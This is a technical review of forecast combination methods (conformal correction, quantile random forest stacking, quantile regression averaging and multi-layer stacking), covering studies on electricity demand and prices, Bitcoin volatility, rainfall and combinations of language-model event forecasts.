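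For hourly demand, even out-of-bag residuals are likely to be too small, because the trees have trained on neighbouring hours. Errors from the rolling procedure are safer here too.

### Conformal correction

*Conformal prediction* adjusts intervals according to how far past outcomes fell outside or inside them. To correct the upper end of a 90% interval, the operator would:

1. Train the stacker on the earlier part of the record.
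2. Issue intervals for n later hours and record demand minus the upper end for each. The result is negative if demand was below the upper end.
3. Sort these n distances and take the one at rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add it to the upper end of each new interval.

With 99 hours, the correction is the 95th smallest distance. The upper end rises by 0.3 gigawatts if the correction is 0.3, and falls by 0.1 if the correction is −0.1, which means it was too high. The lower end gets its own correction in the same way.

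The guarantee comes from the same ranking argument used for the range of past outcomes. If the 99 past hours and the new one are exchangeable, the new distance has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of the old distances. This holds for any stacker, though a bad one will have wide intervals. The method needs at least 19 past hours, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of hours available.

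Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, apply conformal prediction to weighted averages of forecasts without setting data aside. They try many possible values for the next outcome. For each value, they add it to the data, refit the models and the weights, and include the value in the interval if its residual is not unusually large compared with the others. In-sample residuals cause no bias here because the new case is in the sample too, so its residual shrinks like the rest. With a forest, this would mean growing a new forest for every value tried, which is why they also offer a version that splits the data.

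Their coverage guarantee is exact for exchangeable data, but for time series it holds only as the series grows longer, and only if the process doesn't change. In simulated time series with 100 observations, coverage was close to the stated level. They also forecast stock returns in excess of the risk-free rate with 20 models. Equal weights gave more accurate point forecasts than estimated weights, but the intervals for all the methods had about the right coverage. A conformal correction can therefore give intervals the right coverage even when the combination is poor.

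Drift weakens the guarantee because errors from last summer may be a poor guide to errors this winter. Forecasters can respond by recomputing the corrections from a recent window. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a study in which this raised the coverage of three sets of 90% intervals from 52%, 55% and 72% to 90%. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves fewer errors for estimating the tails.

Another response is to adjust each quantile after every outcome. For the 0.95 quantile, a *quantile tracker* might raise the forecast by 0.095 gigawatts whenever demand exceeds it and lower it by 0.005 otherwise. These steps balance when demand exceeds the forecast 5% of the time. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) extends this to many quantiles at once and keeps them in order. The method achieves the right long-run coverage even if an adversary chooses how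 the data change. But the guarantee applies only to the average over time, so the intervals can still miss demand for several hours in a row after a sudden change.

### Combination and conformal correction on British electricity prices

Agrawal and O'Sullivan also tested whether a conformal correction or a combination improves unreliable intervals more. They forecast British day-ahead prices for all 8,759 hours of 2025, using the quantile random forest as a base forecaster for QRA, not as the stacker.

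The forest had 500 trees and 34 predictors, including forecasts of demand and wind power, and was trained on the latest 364 days. The main alternative was a neural network trained on the latest 728 days. QRA predicted each quantile from the base models' quantiles at the same level, using their out-of-sample forecasts from July 2024 onwards. All three were refitted weekly.

The conformal corrections applied only to the neural network, the best single model in the validation period. The fixed version used 4,416 hourly errors from the second half of 2024, and the rolling version used errors from the latest 60 days. The table gives results for 90% intervals, with widths and Winkler scores in pounds per megawatt-hour.

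| Method | Coverage | Average width | Winkler score | Hours covered out of 52 with prices above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile random forest | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 37 |
| Neural network | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 6 |
| Network with fixed correction | 91.2% | 34.3 | 51.3 | 6 |
| Network with rolling correction | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 10 |
| QRA of forest and network | 89.3% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 34 |
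| QRA with a linear benchmark added | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 34 |

The network's overall coverage was already almost right, so the correction had little to improve. At the 80% level, however, coverage was too low at 77.8%. The rolling correction raised it to 80.1%, while the fixed one overshot to 84.8%. Neither improved the Winkler score, even at that level.

QRA did much better because it changed which hours had wide intervals. The conformal method computed one correction for each end of the interval and applied it to every hour, so it couldn't widen the interval only when a price spike was likely. QRA gave the forest more weight in the tails and the network more weight in the centre. The resulting intervals were hardly wider on average than the network's, but they covered 34 of the 52 most expensive hours instead of 6.

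A more selective conformal method might have narrowed the gap, for example by computing separate corrections for hours with high and low expected demand. Each group would need at least 19 past errors for a 90% interval. The study also didn't apply a conformal correction to the forest or to QRA, so it doesn't show whether that would help.

The counts for expensive hours need some caution because many of these hours belonged to the same few episodes, so they are far from 52 independent tests. Selecting hours by their outcome also picks out those when prices were unexpectedly high, so even perfect 90% intervals would probably cover less than 90% of them. This selection effect doesn't explain the difference between 6 and 34, since all the methods were tested on the same hours.

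A forest used as a stacker would also keep past price spikes in its leaves, but it might not give them weight at the right times. The forest in this study could identify risky hours from the wind and demand forecasts, and removing the wind forecasts raised its pinball loss by 38%. A stacker that receives only price forecasts can detect a likely spike only when the base forecasts rise or diverge. Like the forest in this study, it also could not predict a price above the highest in its training data. The highest price was £430 in 2024 and £620 in 2025, so the first price above £430 was bound to fall outside the forest's interval.

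## Tests of forest stacking on electricity demand and cryptocurrency volatility

The British price study used the forest as one of its base forecasters. Grzegorz Dudek, of Częstochowa University of Technology in Poland, has used forests as the stacker in three studies, two on electricity demand and one on the volatility of Bitcoin. In the demand studies, the forest had the lowest average percentage error of the methods he compared, but in the Bitcoin study it did slightly worse on average than some much simpler methods.

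### Quantile forecasts of electricity demand

*Stacking for Probabilistic Short-term Load Forecasting* covers hourly demand in 35 European countries. The sixteen base forecasters include classical statistical models, boosted decision trees and several kinds of neural network. Their training data ended in 2017, and once a day throughout 2018 they forecast demand for every hour of a day, so the stacker could learn from out-of-sample forecasts.

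For each country, Dudek picked 100 test hours from the second half of 2018, about 44 hours apart. For every test hour he fitted a new stacker to all the hours from 1 January up to the hour before. That gives about 4,300 cases at the start of July and 8,700 at the end of December. He compared three ways of turning the sixteen point forecasts into quantiles:

- a quantile random forest
- quantile regression averaging (QRA)
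- *residual simulation*, which takes the point forecast of an ordinary random forest stacker, adds that forest's past errors and reads the quantiles from the resulting distribution

The error in the table is the pinball loss as a percentage of actual demand, averaged over quantiles, hours and countries.

| Method | Percentage quantile error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile random forest | 0.657 | 90.8% |
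| QRA | 0.669 | 90.3% |
| Residual simulation | 0.735 | 59.3% |

Residual simulation had such low coverage because it used the forest's errors on its training data, and those errors are far too small when every leaf holds a single case.

The forest's error was only 1.8% lower than QRA's. The forest was significantly better than residual simulation in 31 countries, but significantly better than QRA in just one. At the usual 5% level, the forest would be expected to win about one of 35 tests by chance if the two stackers were equally good. A hundred hours per country is too few to detect a 2% difference reliably, so the forest may have a small real advantage. Still, an operator with this much data would lose little accuracy by choosing the linear QRA.

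Both stackers had nearly exact coverage, judged against the standard error for 3,500 independent hours, which would be 0.5 percentage points. QRA tends to produce narrow intervals but didn't here, probably because it had more than 4,000 cases to estimate the 17 coefficients for each quantile.

### Training on the most similar hours

The forest did best when trained on the full history with at least ten cases in each leaf. Dudek also tried *local* training, in which the stacker learns only from the 20 to 300 past hours whose forecasts were closest to the current ones. QRA failed on the smallest training sets, while the forest's error changed little.

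QRA fails because a quantile regression with 17 coefficients passes exactly through at least 17 of its training cases. With only twenty cases, that leaves at most three for estimating how far demand tends to be from the forecasts. The equations for the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles can then pass through many of the same points, which makes the interval between them a poor measure of uncertainty.

A forest does not have this difficulty. With twenty cases and at least ten in each leaf, a tree can split only once, so the forest returns something close to the plain distribution of the twenty outcomes. That is a reasonable forecast if the twenty hours were similar to the current one.

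Dudek chose the twenty most similar hours from a record of at least 4,300, covering six months or more, so these results don't show that a forest can work when the whole record is only twenty hours long. Most hours in such a short record would be at the wrong time of day, and none would show how the models perform in a different season. To test a short record, Dudek would have had to shorten the archive first and then look for similar hours in what remained.

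Local training also repeats what the forest already does, since the forest would have given little or no weight to most of the thousands of dissimilar hours that local training discards.

### Comparison with the simple average

The quantile study has no results for the simple average. Dudek (2025), in *Combining Forecasts using Meta-Learning*, provides them for point forecasts, with the same countries and sixteen base models and the same scheme for choosing test hours. He compared the mean and median of the base forecasts with five stackers:

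- a linear regression with an intercept
- a nearest-neighbour method, which takes a weighted average of the outcomes in the most similar past hours
- a small neural network
- an ordinary random forest with 100 trees and leaves of a single case
- a recurrent neural network, which reads the hours in order and carries information from one to the next

| Method | Mean absolute percentage error | Root mean squared error (megawatts) |
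|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.91% | 563 |
| Median | 1.82% | 536 |
| Best base model | 1.70% | 474 |
| Linear regression | 1.63% | 462 |
| Neural network | 1.59% | 425 |
| Recurrent network | 1.55% | 374 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.54% | 423 |
| Random forest | 1.52% | 417 |

The forest's percentage error was 20% lower than the simple average's and 16% lower than the median's. It beat the simple average in every country except Serbia, and the median in every country except Serbia and Albania. The recurrent network did better on squared error, but countries with high demand dominate that measure.

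The significance tests were less one-sided. They compared eight methods with one another in each of 35 countries, so each method took part in 245 comparisons. Most comparisons were inconclusive, but the forest won 33 of its comparisons and lost none, while the simple average won one and lost 48.

The simple average was easy to beat here because the base models differed so much in accuracy. Their percentage errors ranged from 1.70% to 3.83%, and the worst model's mean squared error was seven times the best model's. The best single model beat the simple average in 30 of the 35 countries. Equal weighting gave fifteen-sixteenths of the total weight to models less accurate overall than the best one.

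Linear regression achieved about 72% of the forest's gain over the simple average on either measure, so most of the improvement didn't require a forest. The regression's mean squared error was about a third lower than the simple average's. By the earlier formula for the error added by estimating weights, a gap this large would justify estimating 17 coefficients from little more than 50 independent cases. Dudek had thousands of hours of data, though the hours weren't independent. Convex weights might have done well too, but he didn't test them. He also didn't try averaging only the better models, which a sensible operator would probably do first.

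Nonlinearity helped somewhat. The forest's percentage error was 7% lower than the linear regression's, compared with a 1.8% difference between the quantile forest and QRA, but the two comparisons use different scores and leaf sizes. The linear regression also minimises squared error, so unusual hours affect its coefficients more than they would affect a median regression's. The small neural network worked best with a single hidden unit, which Dudek takes as a sign that the relationship between the base forecasts and demand is only mildly nonlinear.

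### Where the improvement came from

The simple average's mean percentage error was only −0.08%, so the base models had little overall bias for a stacker to remove. But larger biases in individual countries could cancel out in that figure.

The forest's prediction also fell outside the range of the base forecasts in only 34 of 3,500 test hours. In 18 of those hours, actual demand was outside the range on the same side, and in 23 the forest was more accurate than the median. In the other 99% of hours, some convex combination of the sixteen forecasts would have matched the forest's prediction. Those weights would have had to change from hour to hour, so fixed weights could not have done the same, but the forest's ability to predict outside the range contributed little.

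The recurrent network did this far more often, in 447 hours. It was more accurate than the median in 244 of those hours, but more accurate than the forest in fewer than half.

Dudek also calculated how useful each base model was for predicting demand. The most accurate model ranked first on both of his measures, and a hybrid of a neural network and fuzzy logic ranked second, although it had one of the highest errors of the sixteen. That fits Bates and Granger's advice to keep weaker forecasts, but the scores don't measure how much accuracy a stacker would lose without the hybrid.

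The results table may make the stackers look slightly more accurate than they are, because it gives the best version of each, and Dudek seems to have chosen these versions by their errors on the test hours. The effect should be small for the forest, because he used default settings and its error depended little on the number of training cases. It could be larger for the recurrent network, which he tried with three ways of selecting training hours and several record lengths.

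That network was also the only stacker he tested on short, recent windows, from one day to three weeks. It did best with one week. So a learned combination can work with a short window, at least when the base models have years of training data, but this result doesn't carry over to forests.

### Information the base models didn't have

The base models issued their forecasts once a day, but the stackers trained on outcomes up to the hour before the one they forecast. To forecast demand at 6 p.m., a stacker could use demand at 5 p.m., which was not yet available when the base models made their forecasts. Depending on the time of day, the stackers had up to 23 hours of extra data.

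Using outcomes from earlier the same day isn't leakage if the combined forecast is for the next hour, but an operator who must schedule power stations a day ahead doesn't have those outcomes. They give the stackers an advantage over the mean and median, which can't use them. If all the models have been too low since the morning, a forest can learn this from the earlier hours, provided that the forecasts for those hours were similar enough to the current ones to fall in the same leaves.

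If the simple average's errors in consecutive hours had a correlation of 0.7 and equal variances, adding 0.7 times the latest error to the next forecast would reduce the error variance by 0.7², or 49%. The forest's mean squared error was 45% lower than the simple average's. An average with this correction would be a fairer benchmark for forecasts an hour ahead, but Dudek doesn't test one or report the correlation.

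But the extra data can't explain the whole advantage. The linear regression weighted thousands of hours equally, so the latest 23 could barely affect its coefficients, and it still beat the simple average comfortably. The reason for the forest's further gain over the regression is less certain. Some of the gain may come from better use of nonlinear patterns and some from finding close matches earlier the same day.

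In one of Dudek's examples, test hour 25 in Poland, Spain and Greece, most base models were far from actual demand, and the stackers were much closer than the mean and median. Evenly spaced test hours would put hour 25 around 15 August, a public holiday in all three countries. If it fell on the holiday, the stackers may have benefited from data on demand earlier that day.

A simple check would be to repeat the experiment with each stacker's training data ending when the base models issued their forecasts. The comparison between the quantile forest and QRA has the same limitation, although both methods received the same data.

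### Bitcoin volatility

In *Probabilistic Forecasting Cryptocurrencies Volatility*, Dudek, Orzeszko and Fiszeder forecast Bitcoin's *realized variance*, a measure of how much its price moves within a day, calculated as the sum of squared returns over 288 five-minute intervals. Twelve base models forecast the variance for each day from 2019 to 2021. The researchers tested the stackers on the 365 days of 2021, refitting them for each test day on all earlier days since the start of 2019, which gave between 731 and 1,095 training cases.

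Residual simulation worked differently in this study. The researchers added a model's past forecast errors directly to its new forecast, without using a forest. They did this for each of the twelve base models and for their mean and median. The table shows the versions that used the logarithm of the variance. All figures are relative to the simple average, and lower is better. The first two columns use the continuous ranked probability score.

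| Method | Average score over all days | Score on the median day | Winkler score of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression with past errors | 99 | 104 | 100 |
| Median with past errors | 99 | 105 | 102 |
| Simple average with past errors | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| QRA | 100 | 102 | 99 |
| Quantile random forest | 102 | 95 | 98 |

Ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, had the best average score of all the methods. Its small lead over the simple average means little, because nobody could have known at the start of 2021 which of the twelve base models would come first.

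The forest did best on a typical day but had the worst average score of these five methods, so it must have done badly on a small number of days. Dudek and colleagues conclude that it is more sensitive to outliers than QRA. This is probably because an extremely volatile day has few similar days in the record, so the forest gives weight to calmer ones.

For 90% intervals, the forest tied for the best score of all 36 methods. The intervals from the forest, QRA and residual simulation on logarithms were all too wide and too low. QRA also produced quantiles in the wrong order in nearly 12% of cases, which can't happen with a forest.

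The researchers also gave the stackers the variance of the previous day, week and month as extra predictors. This didn't improve the average score of either stacker, perhaps because the base models had already used the same information.

### Why the order changed

Residual simulation came last by a wide margin on electricity demand, but one version came first on Bitcoin, mainly because the two studies used different errors. The demand study took errors from a forest's own training data. The Bitcoin study took them from days that the base models hadn't seen, so its errors were about the right size. The poor result on demand therefore isn't evidence against residual simulation done properly. Neither demand study tested the obvious benchmark for intervals, the simple average plus its own past forecast errors.

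Taking logarithms also helped residual simulation. Adding an error of 0.4 to the logarithm of a forecast multiplies the forecast by about 1.5, whatever its level, so the interval becomes twice as wide when the forecast variance doubles. A forest would have to learn this pattern from past cases. With raw variances, residual simulation gave every day the same spread, and about 3.5% of its quantile forecasts were negative, which is impossible for a variance. The forest's score was almost the same with or without logarithms. Taking logarithms of the base forecasts doesn't change their order, so a tree can split the cases in the same ways, although taking logarithms of the outcomes can change which split it chooses.

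Stacking probably lost its advantage over the simple average partly because the Bitcoin models were more alike in accuracy. With logarithms and residual simulation, nine of the twelve had average scores within 5% of one another, so better weights could improve the forecasts only a little. The Bitcoin stackers also had about one-sixth to one-eighth as many training cases as the demand stackers, though successive days are less repetitive than successive hours. And they didn't have the advantage of more recent data, because the base models forecast one day ahead and could use the same past days.

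The study can't separate these explanations. It covers one currency in one year, and differences of 2% or 3% among 36 methods could easily change in another year.

### Forests elsewhere in forecast combination

*Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (2018) tests a close relative of forest stacking in weather forecasting. The method trains a separate quantile forest for each weather station on that station's past forecasts and observations, and can use other predictors too. The forecasts come from an *ensemble*, a set of runs of a weather model with slightly different starting conditions. The task differs from combining sixteen distinct models because one run usually has no lasting advantage over another. The researchers also tried a generalized random forest, but it didn't improve the forecasts.

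Other studies use the quantile forest as one of the base forecasters. *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* (2018) does this for electricity demand, and *A stacked ensemble method for forecasting influenza-like illness visit volumes* does it for emergency department visits. Their results don't show how well a forest would work as the stacker. Studies that use boosted trees as the stacker don't show this either, because boosting, unlike a random forest, builds each tree to correct the ones before it.

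Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2023), in *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*, also used quantile forests as base forecasters. They forecast five-minute electricity prices in South Australia from 2018 to 2021, using prices, weather forecasts and the time of day as predictors. They compared forests trained on the latest month, three months and year of data. Over the four years, the one-year forest was more accurate than the one-month forest at every quantile they tested.

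Around the start of 2020, however, the one-month forest did consistently better. Cornell and colleagues link this to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when older data became a poor guide. Later that year, once the longer record included enough data from the new conditions, the one-year forest was slightly ahead again. Cornell and colleagues combined all three forests in a linear quantile regression, refitted every day on the latest month, so that the weights could shift towards whichever forest had recently done better.

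Even the one-month forest had about 8,600 training cases, more than most of Dudek's demand stackers had. But those cases came from only thirty days, so they included perhaps four Saturdays and very few kinds of weather.

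## Large comparisons of learned combinations and simple averages

Dudek's forest came first on electricity demand but not on Bitcoin. Two kinds of data are too few to show how often a learned combination beats an average, but some larger benchmarks can show this. In the most recent one, learned convex weights usually beat the median of the base forecasts by a few percent, while boosted trees did better on some data and far worse on other data.

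### Thirty-three methods on fifty datasets

Bosch and colleagues compared 33 combination methods on 50 datasets, which contain about 90,000 series on subjects such as electricity use, traffic, retail sales and disease. They used the same 11 base forecasters throughout. The simplest repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. The others include exponential smoothing, boosted trees, several neural networks and a *pretrained model*, which was trained on a large collection of other series and needs no training on the new one.

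The test window was the last stretch of each series, as long as the forecast horizon. The rolling procedure produced base forecasts for the five windows before it, and the combination methods trained on those windows.

The table gives each method's average error relative to the error of the median of the base forecasts. The quantile error is the pinball loss over nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9. Bosch and colleagues tried several versions of most methods, and the table shows the version of each with the best average rank.

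| Method | Quantile error | Point error | Datasets where it had the lowest quantile error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the base forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 |
| Single base model with the best past record | 1.001 | 1.026 | 9 |
| Weights from a formula based on past errors | 0.963 | 0.989 | 3 |
| Greedy selection of convex weights | 0.952 | 0.975 | 4 |
| Linear stacker | 0.947 | 0.975 | 3 |
| Nonlinear stacker (boosted trees) | 1.011 | 1.033 | 4 |
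| Single stacker with the best past record | 0.973 | 0.967 | 1 |
| Stacking in several layers | 0.945 | 0.954 | 20 |

Choosing the best version by its test results makes methods with many versions, such as the linear stacker with 18, look better than they are. Multi-layer stacking had only one version, so it got no such advantage. Bosch and colleagues also ran everything with a single random seed, so a difference as small as 0.947 versus 0.945 could be due to chance.

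The best linear stacker used convex weights. For point forecasts, it had one weight for each of the 11 base models, shared by every series in the dataset. For quantiles, it had a separate set of 11 weights for each of the nine levels. None of the 18 versions had an intercept or allowed negative weights, so the comparison did not test quantile regression averaging (QRA) in its usual form. The results do show that better convex weights alone can reduce the median's quantile error by about 5%.

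The most flexible linear version had a separate weight for every model, series, quantile and step of the horizon. On the 32,436 monthly series from the M4 competition, it had about 58 million weights, with only five past outcomes for each series and step. The best-performing versions shared weights across series and steps.

The advantage of learned weights also depended on the base forecasters. When Bosch and colleagues removed the five most accurate forecasters and repeated the quantile test with the other six, the linear stacker's advantage over the median shrank from 5.3% to 2.2%. Multi-layer stacking kept its advantage, with an error of 0.947.

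### Frequent small gains and a few large losses

The linear stacker had a lower quantile error than the median on 38 of the 50 datasets, a higher error on 11 and practically the same error on the remaining one. Its worst result was on eight series of hourly electricity load from a 2017 competition, where its error was 46% higher than the median's. Its weights were fitted to five 48-hour windows, a total of only ten days, and evidently didn't suit the next two days. Picking the single model with the best past record did even worse, with an error more than two and a half times the median's.

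The boosted trees beat the median on 31 of the 50 datasets, but a few very bad results raised their average error above the median's. On a solar power dataset, their error was 2.9 times the median's, and without that dataset their average would have been 0.989 instead of 1.011. On the monthly M4 series, their error was twice the median's.

The number of training cases is misleading for the solar data. The trees had 65,760 cases (137 series, five windows and 96 steps per window), but the steps are ten minutes long, so all these cases come from the same 80 hours. Each window lasts 16 hours, so successive windows also cover different parts of the day. The stacker was trained on many solar series but only three or four days of weather, which is probably why it failed so badly.

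The trees failed on the monthly M4 series despite having almost three million cases covering 90 months, so a shortage of cases can't explain the failure. Greedy selection also did badly there. Its error was 38% higher than the median's and identical to that of the single model with the best past record, so it had probably put all its weight on that model. For several methods, results in the past windows seem to have been a poor guide to results in the test window.

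Each dataset had only one test window, so some of these extreme results may be bad luck. The solar result, for instance, depends on a single 16-hour period. The average over 50 datasets is much more reliable than the result on any one of them.

Bosch and colleagues tested boosted trees and a neural network as nonlinear stackers, each with and without rescaling, but not a random forest. The best version of the trees standardised the base forecasts, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and then converted its own forecast back to the original units. A random forest could do the same. If the mean and standard deviation came from the current forecasts, this would also loosen the forest's restriction to the range of outcomes in its training data, much as training it on the differences between the outcomes and the simple average would.

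### Stacking in several layers

No single stacker was best everywhere, so Bosch and colleagues also combined the stackers. The first layer consists of the 11 base forecasters and the second of 14 stackers, which include the median, greedy selection, nine linear stackers and three nonlinear ones. A third layer takes a weighted average of the stackers' forecasts. Training it takes five steps:

1. Use the rolling procedure to obtain base forecasts for all five past windows.
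2. Train the 14 stackers on the first four windows.
3. Use these stackers to forecast the fifth window.
4. Choose convex weights for the stackers by greedy selection, according to their forecasts for the fifth window.
5. Retrain the stackers on all five windows and keep the weights from step 4.

The third layer needs out-of-sample forecasts for the same reason as an ordinary stacker, and the fifth window supplies them. Retraining in step 5 lets the stackers learn from the most recent data. Skipping it raised the average quantile error from 0.945 to 0.950 but cut training time by about a third.

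The third layer sets its weights separately for each dataset, which is why boosted trees still received weight. They were the best of the eight methods on four datasets, including pedestrian counts and passenger numbers on the Beijing subway. On the subway data, their error was 7% lower than the linear stacker's. A method that is poor on average can therefore be worth keeping if the third layer can give it more weight on the datasets where it works. Boosted trees may also make different errors from the linear stackers, so some errors cancel when the third layer averages them. All 14 stackers received some weight on average, and weighting them gave a lower quantile error than picking one (0.945 compared with 0.973).

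However, the third layer compares the stackers on only one window. On the solar data, picking the single best stacker gave exactly the same error as the boosted trees, so the trees had apparently done best in the fifth window, but they then failed in the test window. Stacking in several layers spread the weight more widely, but its error was still 2.2 times the median's. The linear stacker's error was only 16% higher than the median's.

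Most methods came within 20% of the best one on 39 datasets, and stacking in several layers usually came first or second on these. On the other 11, where the methods differed more, it tended to do badly. Bosch and colleagues suggest that the third layer may need more than one window. The poor results on those 11 datasets explain how stacking in several layers could win on 20 datasets and still have almost the same average error as the linear stacker. Without the solar data, the averages would be about 0.93 and 0.94.

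The extra accuracy requires much more computing time. Once the base forecasts existed, the linear stacker typically took 11 seconds to train for quantile forecasts, and stacking in several layers took 12 minutes. Twelve minutes is practical for a daily forecast of electricity demand, but less so for a retailer who must repeat the training for many datasets.

### From one window to five

Bosch and colleagues also repeated the quantile test with one to four past windows instead of five. The nonlinear stacker gained the most from additional windows. Stacking in several layers already had the lowest error with two windows, one for training the stackers and one for weighting them, and the linear stacker came second. Picking the single best base model worked better with one window than with more. They take this as a sign that older results are less useful for predicting which model will do well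 next.

Even one window contains many cases. For the monthly M4 data, it covers 18 months of outcomes for each of 32,436 series, or more than half a million cases. Every dataset in the benchmark had at least five series, and the smallest number of training cases across five windows was 960. An operator with one series and a few weeks of past forecasts has far less data, so the good results with two windows don't apply there.

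### Earlier comparisons

Simple averages did better than trained stackers in an earlier test on 16,471 series. Gastinger, Nicolas and colleagues (2021), in *A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, combined nine base models, mostly statistical ones, on data from three forecasting competitions and a collection of US economic series. Their stackers included linear regression, two kinds of boosted trees and an ordinary random forest, all with default settings. When they ranked every method on every series, the group with the best average ranks contained only combinations that used equal weights or weights from formulas based on past errors.

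A combination method had the lowest error on 71.3% of the series. This isn't strong support for combining, because 54 versions of the combination methods were compared with nine base models. If every method had had the same chance of winning, a combination would have won about 86% of the time. The three methods with the most wins were base models. Averages rarely came first on a series but also rarely did badly, so they had good average ranks.

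Bosch and colleagues attribute the success of simple averages in early studies to small datasets, statistical base models and a focus on point forecasts. The two comparisons here probably differ mainly because of the amount of data per stacker. Gastinger and colleagues trained most of their stackers on one series at a time, whereas the best stackers in the newer benchmark learned one set of weights from all the series in a dataset. The random forest's poor ranks in the 2021 test are therefore evidence against training a forest on a single, often short, series of ordinary business or economic data, but weaker evidence against training one on thousands of cases.

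FFORMA, the method that sets convex weights from the features of a series, was an exception, because it had learned from many M4 series. It had the second-best average rank on data from the older M3 competition and was in the leading group on M4. But on retail sales from the M5 competition it came 50th. Gastinger and colleagues suspect that patterns from the M4 data didn't carry over, and that FFORMA's features missed the effects of prices and promotions. The best method on the retail data used boosted trees to adjust the forecasts of a single base model, with prices and promotions as extra predictors. It did well even when the base model repeated the last observed value, so much of its success came from the added information rather than from combining forecasts.

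The M4 experiments by Cawood and van Zyl show the same mixture of small gains and large losses as the newer benchmark. On the median series, their neural stacker beat the simple average in all six groups, including the hourly group, where it scored 0.685 compared with 0.738. But a minority of very bad forecasts made its mean score on the hourly series much worse than that of the simple average.

FFORMA did much better than the simple average on the hourly series because the base forecasters differed so much in accuracy. The best had an average score of 0.440 and the worst 1.556, so equal weights gave poor forecasts a lot of influence. On the daily series, where FFORMA had almost no lead, the five scores ranged only from 0.981 to 1.047.

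### Forests as combiners of rainfall estimates

Papacharalampous, Tyralis and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble learning for predictive uncertainty estimation*, compared quantile random forests directly with other stackers. They estimated monthly rainfall at 1,421 weather stations in the United States from satellite measurements, which cover the whole country but are less accurate than rain gauges. The satellite and gauge measurements are from the same month, so this isn't forecasting, but the combination problem is the same.

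They used six methods to estimate quantiles:

- linear quantile regression
- a quantile random forest
- a generalized random forest
- two kinds of boosted trees
- a neural network

The researchers used each method both as a base model and as a stacker. They divided 91,623 cases at random into three equal parts. They trained the base models on the first part and trained the stackers on the base models' estimates for the second. They then refitted the base models to the first two parts together and scored everything on the third. To estimate the 0.95 quantile, for example, a stacker received the six base estimates of that quantile.

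The linear stacker and the neural network took the first two places at all 15 quantile levels, from 0.025 to 0.975. Their pinball losses were 3.9% to 9.0% lower than those of linear quantile regression applied directly to the satellite data. Both kinds of forest therefore did worse as stackers than the linear stacker, even with about 30,000 training cases. LightGBM, one of the two kinds of boosted trees, was the best base model but the worst stacker.

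These results make sense because the two tasks are different. Rainfall at a station can depend on the satellite data in complicated ways that trees are good at finding. But once six models have each estimated the 0.95 quantile, the best combination may be close to a weighted average of the six. A linear stacker can represent that with seven coefficients, while a forest has to approximate it in steps from the outcomes in its leaves, which adds error.

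The mean and the median of the six estimates did worse than the best base model, LightGBM, which reduced the pinball loss by 2.6% to 8.1% on its own. Equal weights diluted a strong model with weaker ones, as they did in Dudek's study of electricity demand. Learned combinations helped most at the top of the distribution. At the 0.975 level, the neural stacker's improvement was 8.95%, compared with 5.85% for LightGBM.

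The random split is a weakness because nearby stations often have similar rainfall in the same month, and one can end up in the training data and another in the test data. Such near-matches should help a forest more than a linear formula. The linear stacker still did better than the forests, and it probably would have with a stricter split too. Papacharalampous and colleagues expect flexible stackers to do better with daily data, which would provide almost 30 times as many cases.

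A related rainfall study, *Combinations of distributional regression algorithms with application in uncertainty estimation* (2024), combined its models, which included forests, using only linear quantile regression and equal weights. The combination learned by linear quantile regression beat the individual models at most quantile levels.

### AI forecasters of yes-or-no events

Researchers have recently started to combine forecasts from large language models, which can estimate the probability of events such as an election result from news articles. These studies concern yes-or-no events, not quantities, and none of the combinations described here uses a random forest. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

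*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that learned weights did much better than equal weights on forecasts from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects predictions about future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. The study divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions, then tested whether two weaker forecasters in a group could together match its strongest one. Of 1,121 pairs, 28.1% did so with learned linear weights and 6.2% with a simple average. The learned combination was at least as good as both of its members for 96% of pairs, compared with 66% for the simple average.

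This was an easy setting for learned weights because each pair needed only two, and even the smallest group had about 500 training cases. Estimating two free weights from 500 cases would add only about 0.4% to the expected squared error, according to the earlier formula. Larger combinations brought little further benefit. At least one pair matched the strongest forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups, at least one set of three did so in 12, and sets of four or five did so in 11.

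The weights had to be non-negative but didn't have to sum to one, so they could also correct a shared tendency to state probabilities that were too high. Peng and colleagues report that correcting each forecaster separately doesn't generally explain the gains, but some of the difference between 28.1% and 6.2% may still come from not requiring the weights to sum to one. They split the questions at random, so closely related questions could appear in both the training and the test data. This probably had little effect, because they fitted only two weights.

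Equal weights are harder to beat when the forecasts come from repeated runs of one system, because no run has a lasting advantage that would justify giving it more weight. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that researches each question several times and combines the answers. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. The median and a trimmed mean scored within 0.0002 of the average.

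More elaborate methods helped only when they added information or corrected a bias that all the runs shared. A language model that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 of their average. When the model could also search for facts to settle disagreements between the runs, the score improved to 0.1125. Language models tend to state probabilities too close to 50%, and correcting the average with a fixed formula that moves it towards 0 or 1 helped more than search, improving the score to 0.1076. Fitting the formula to other questions from the same set hardly improved on this (0.1071), and fitting it to a different benchmark gave a worse score (0.1104).

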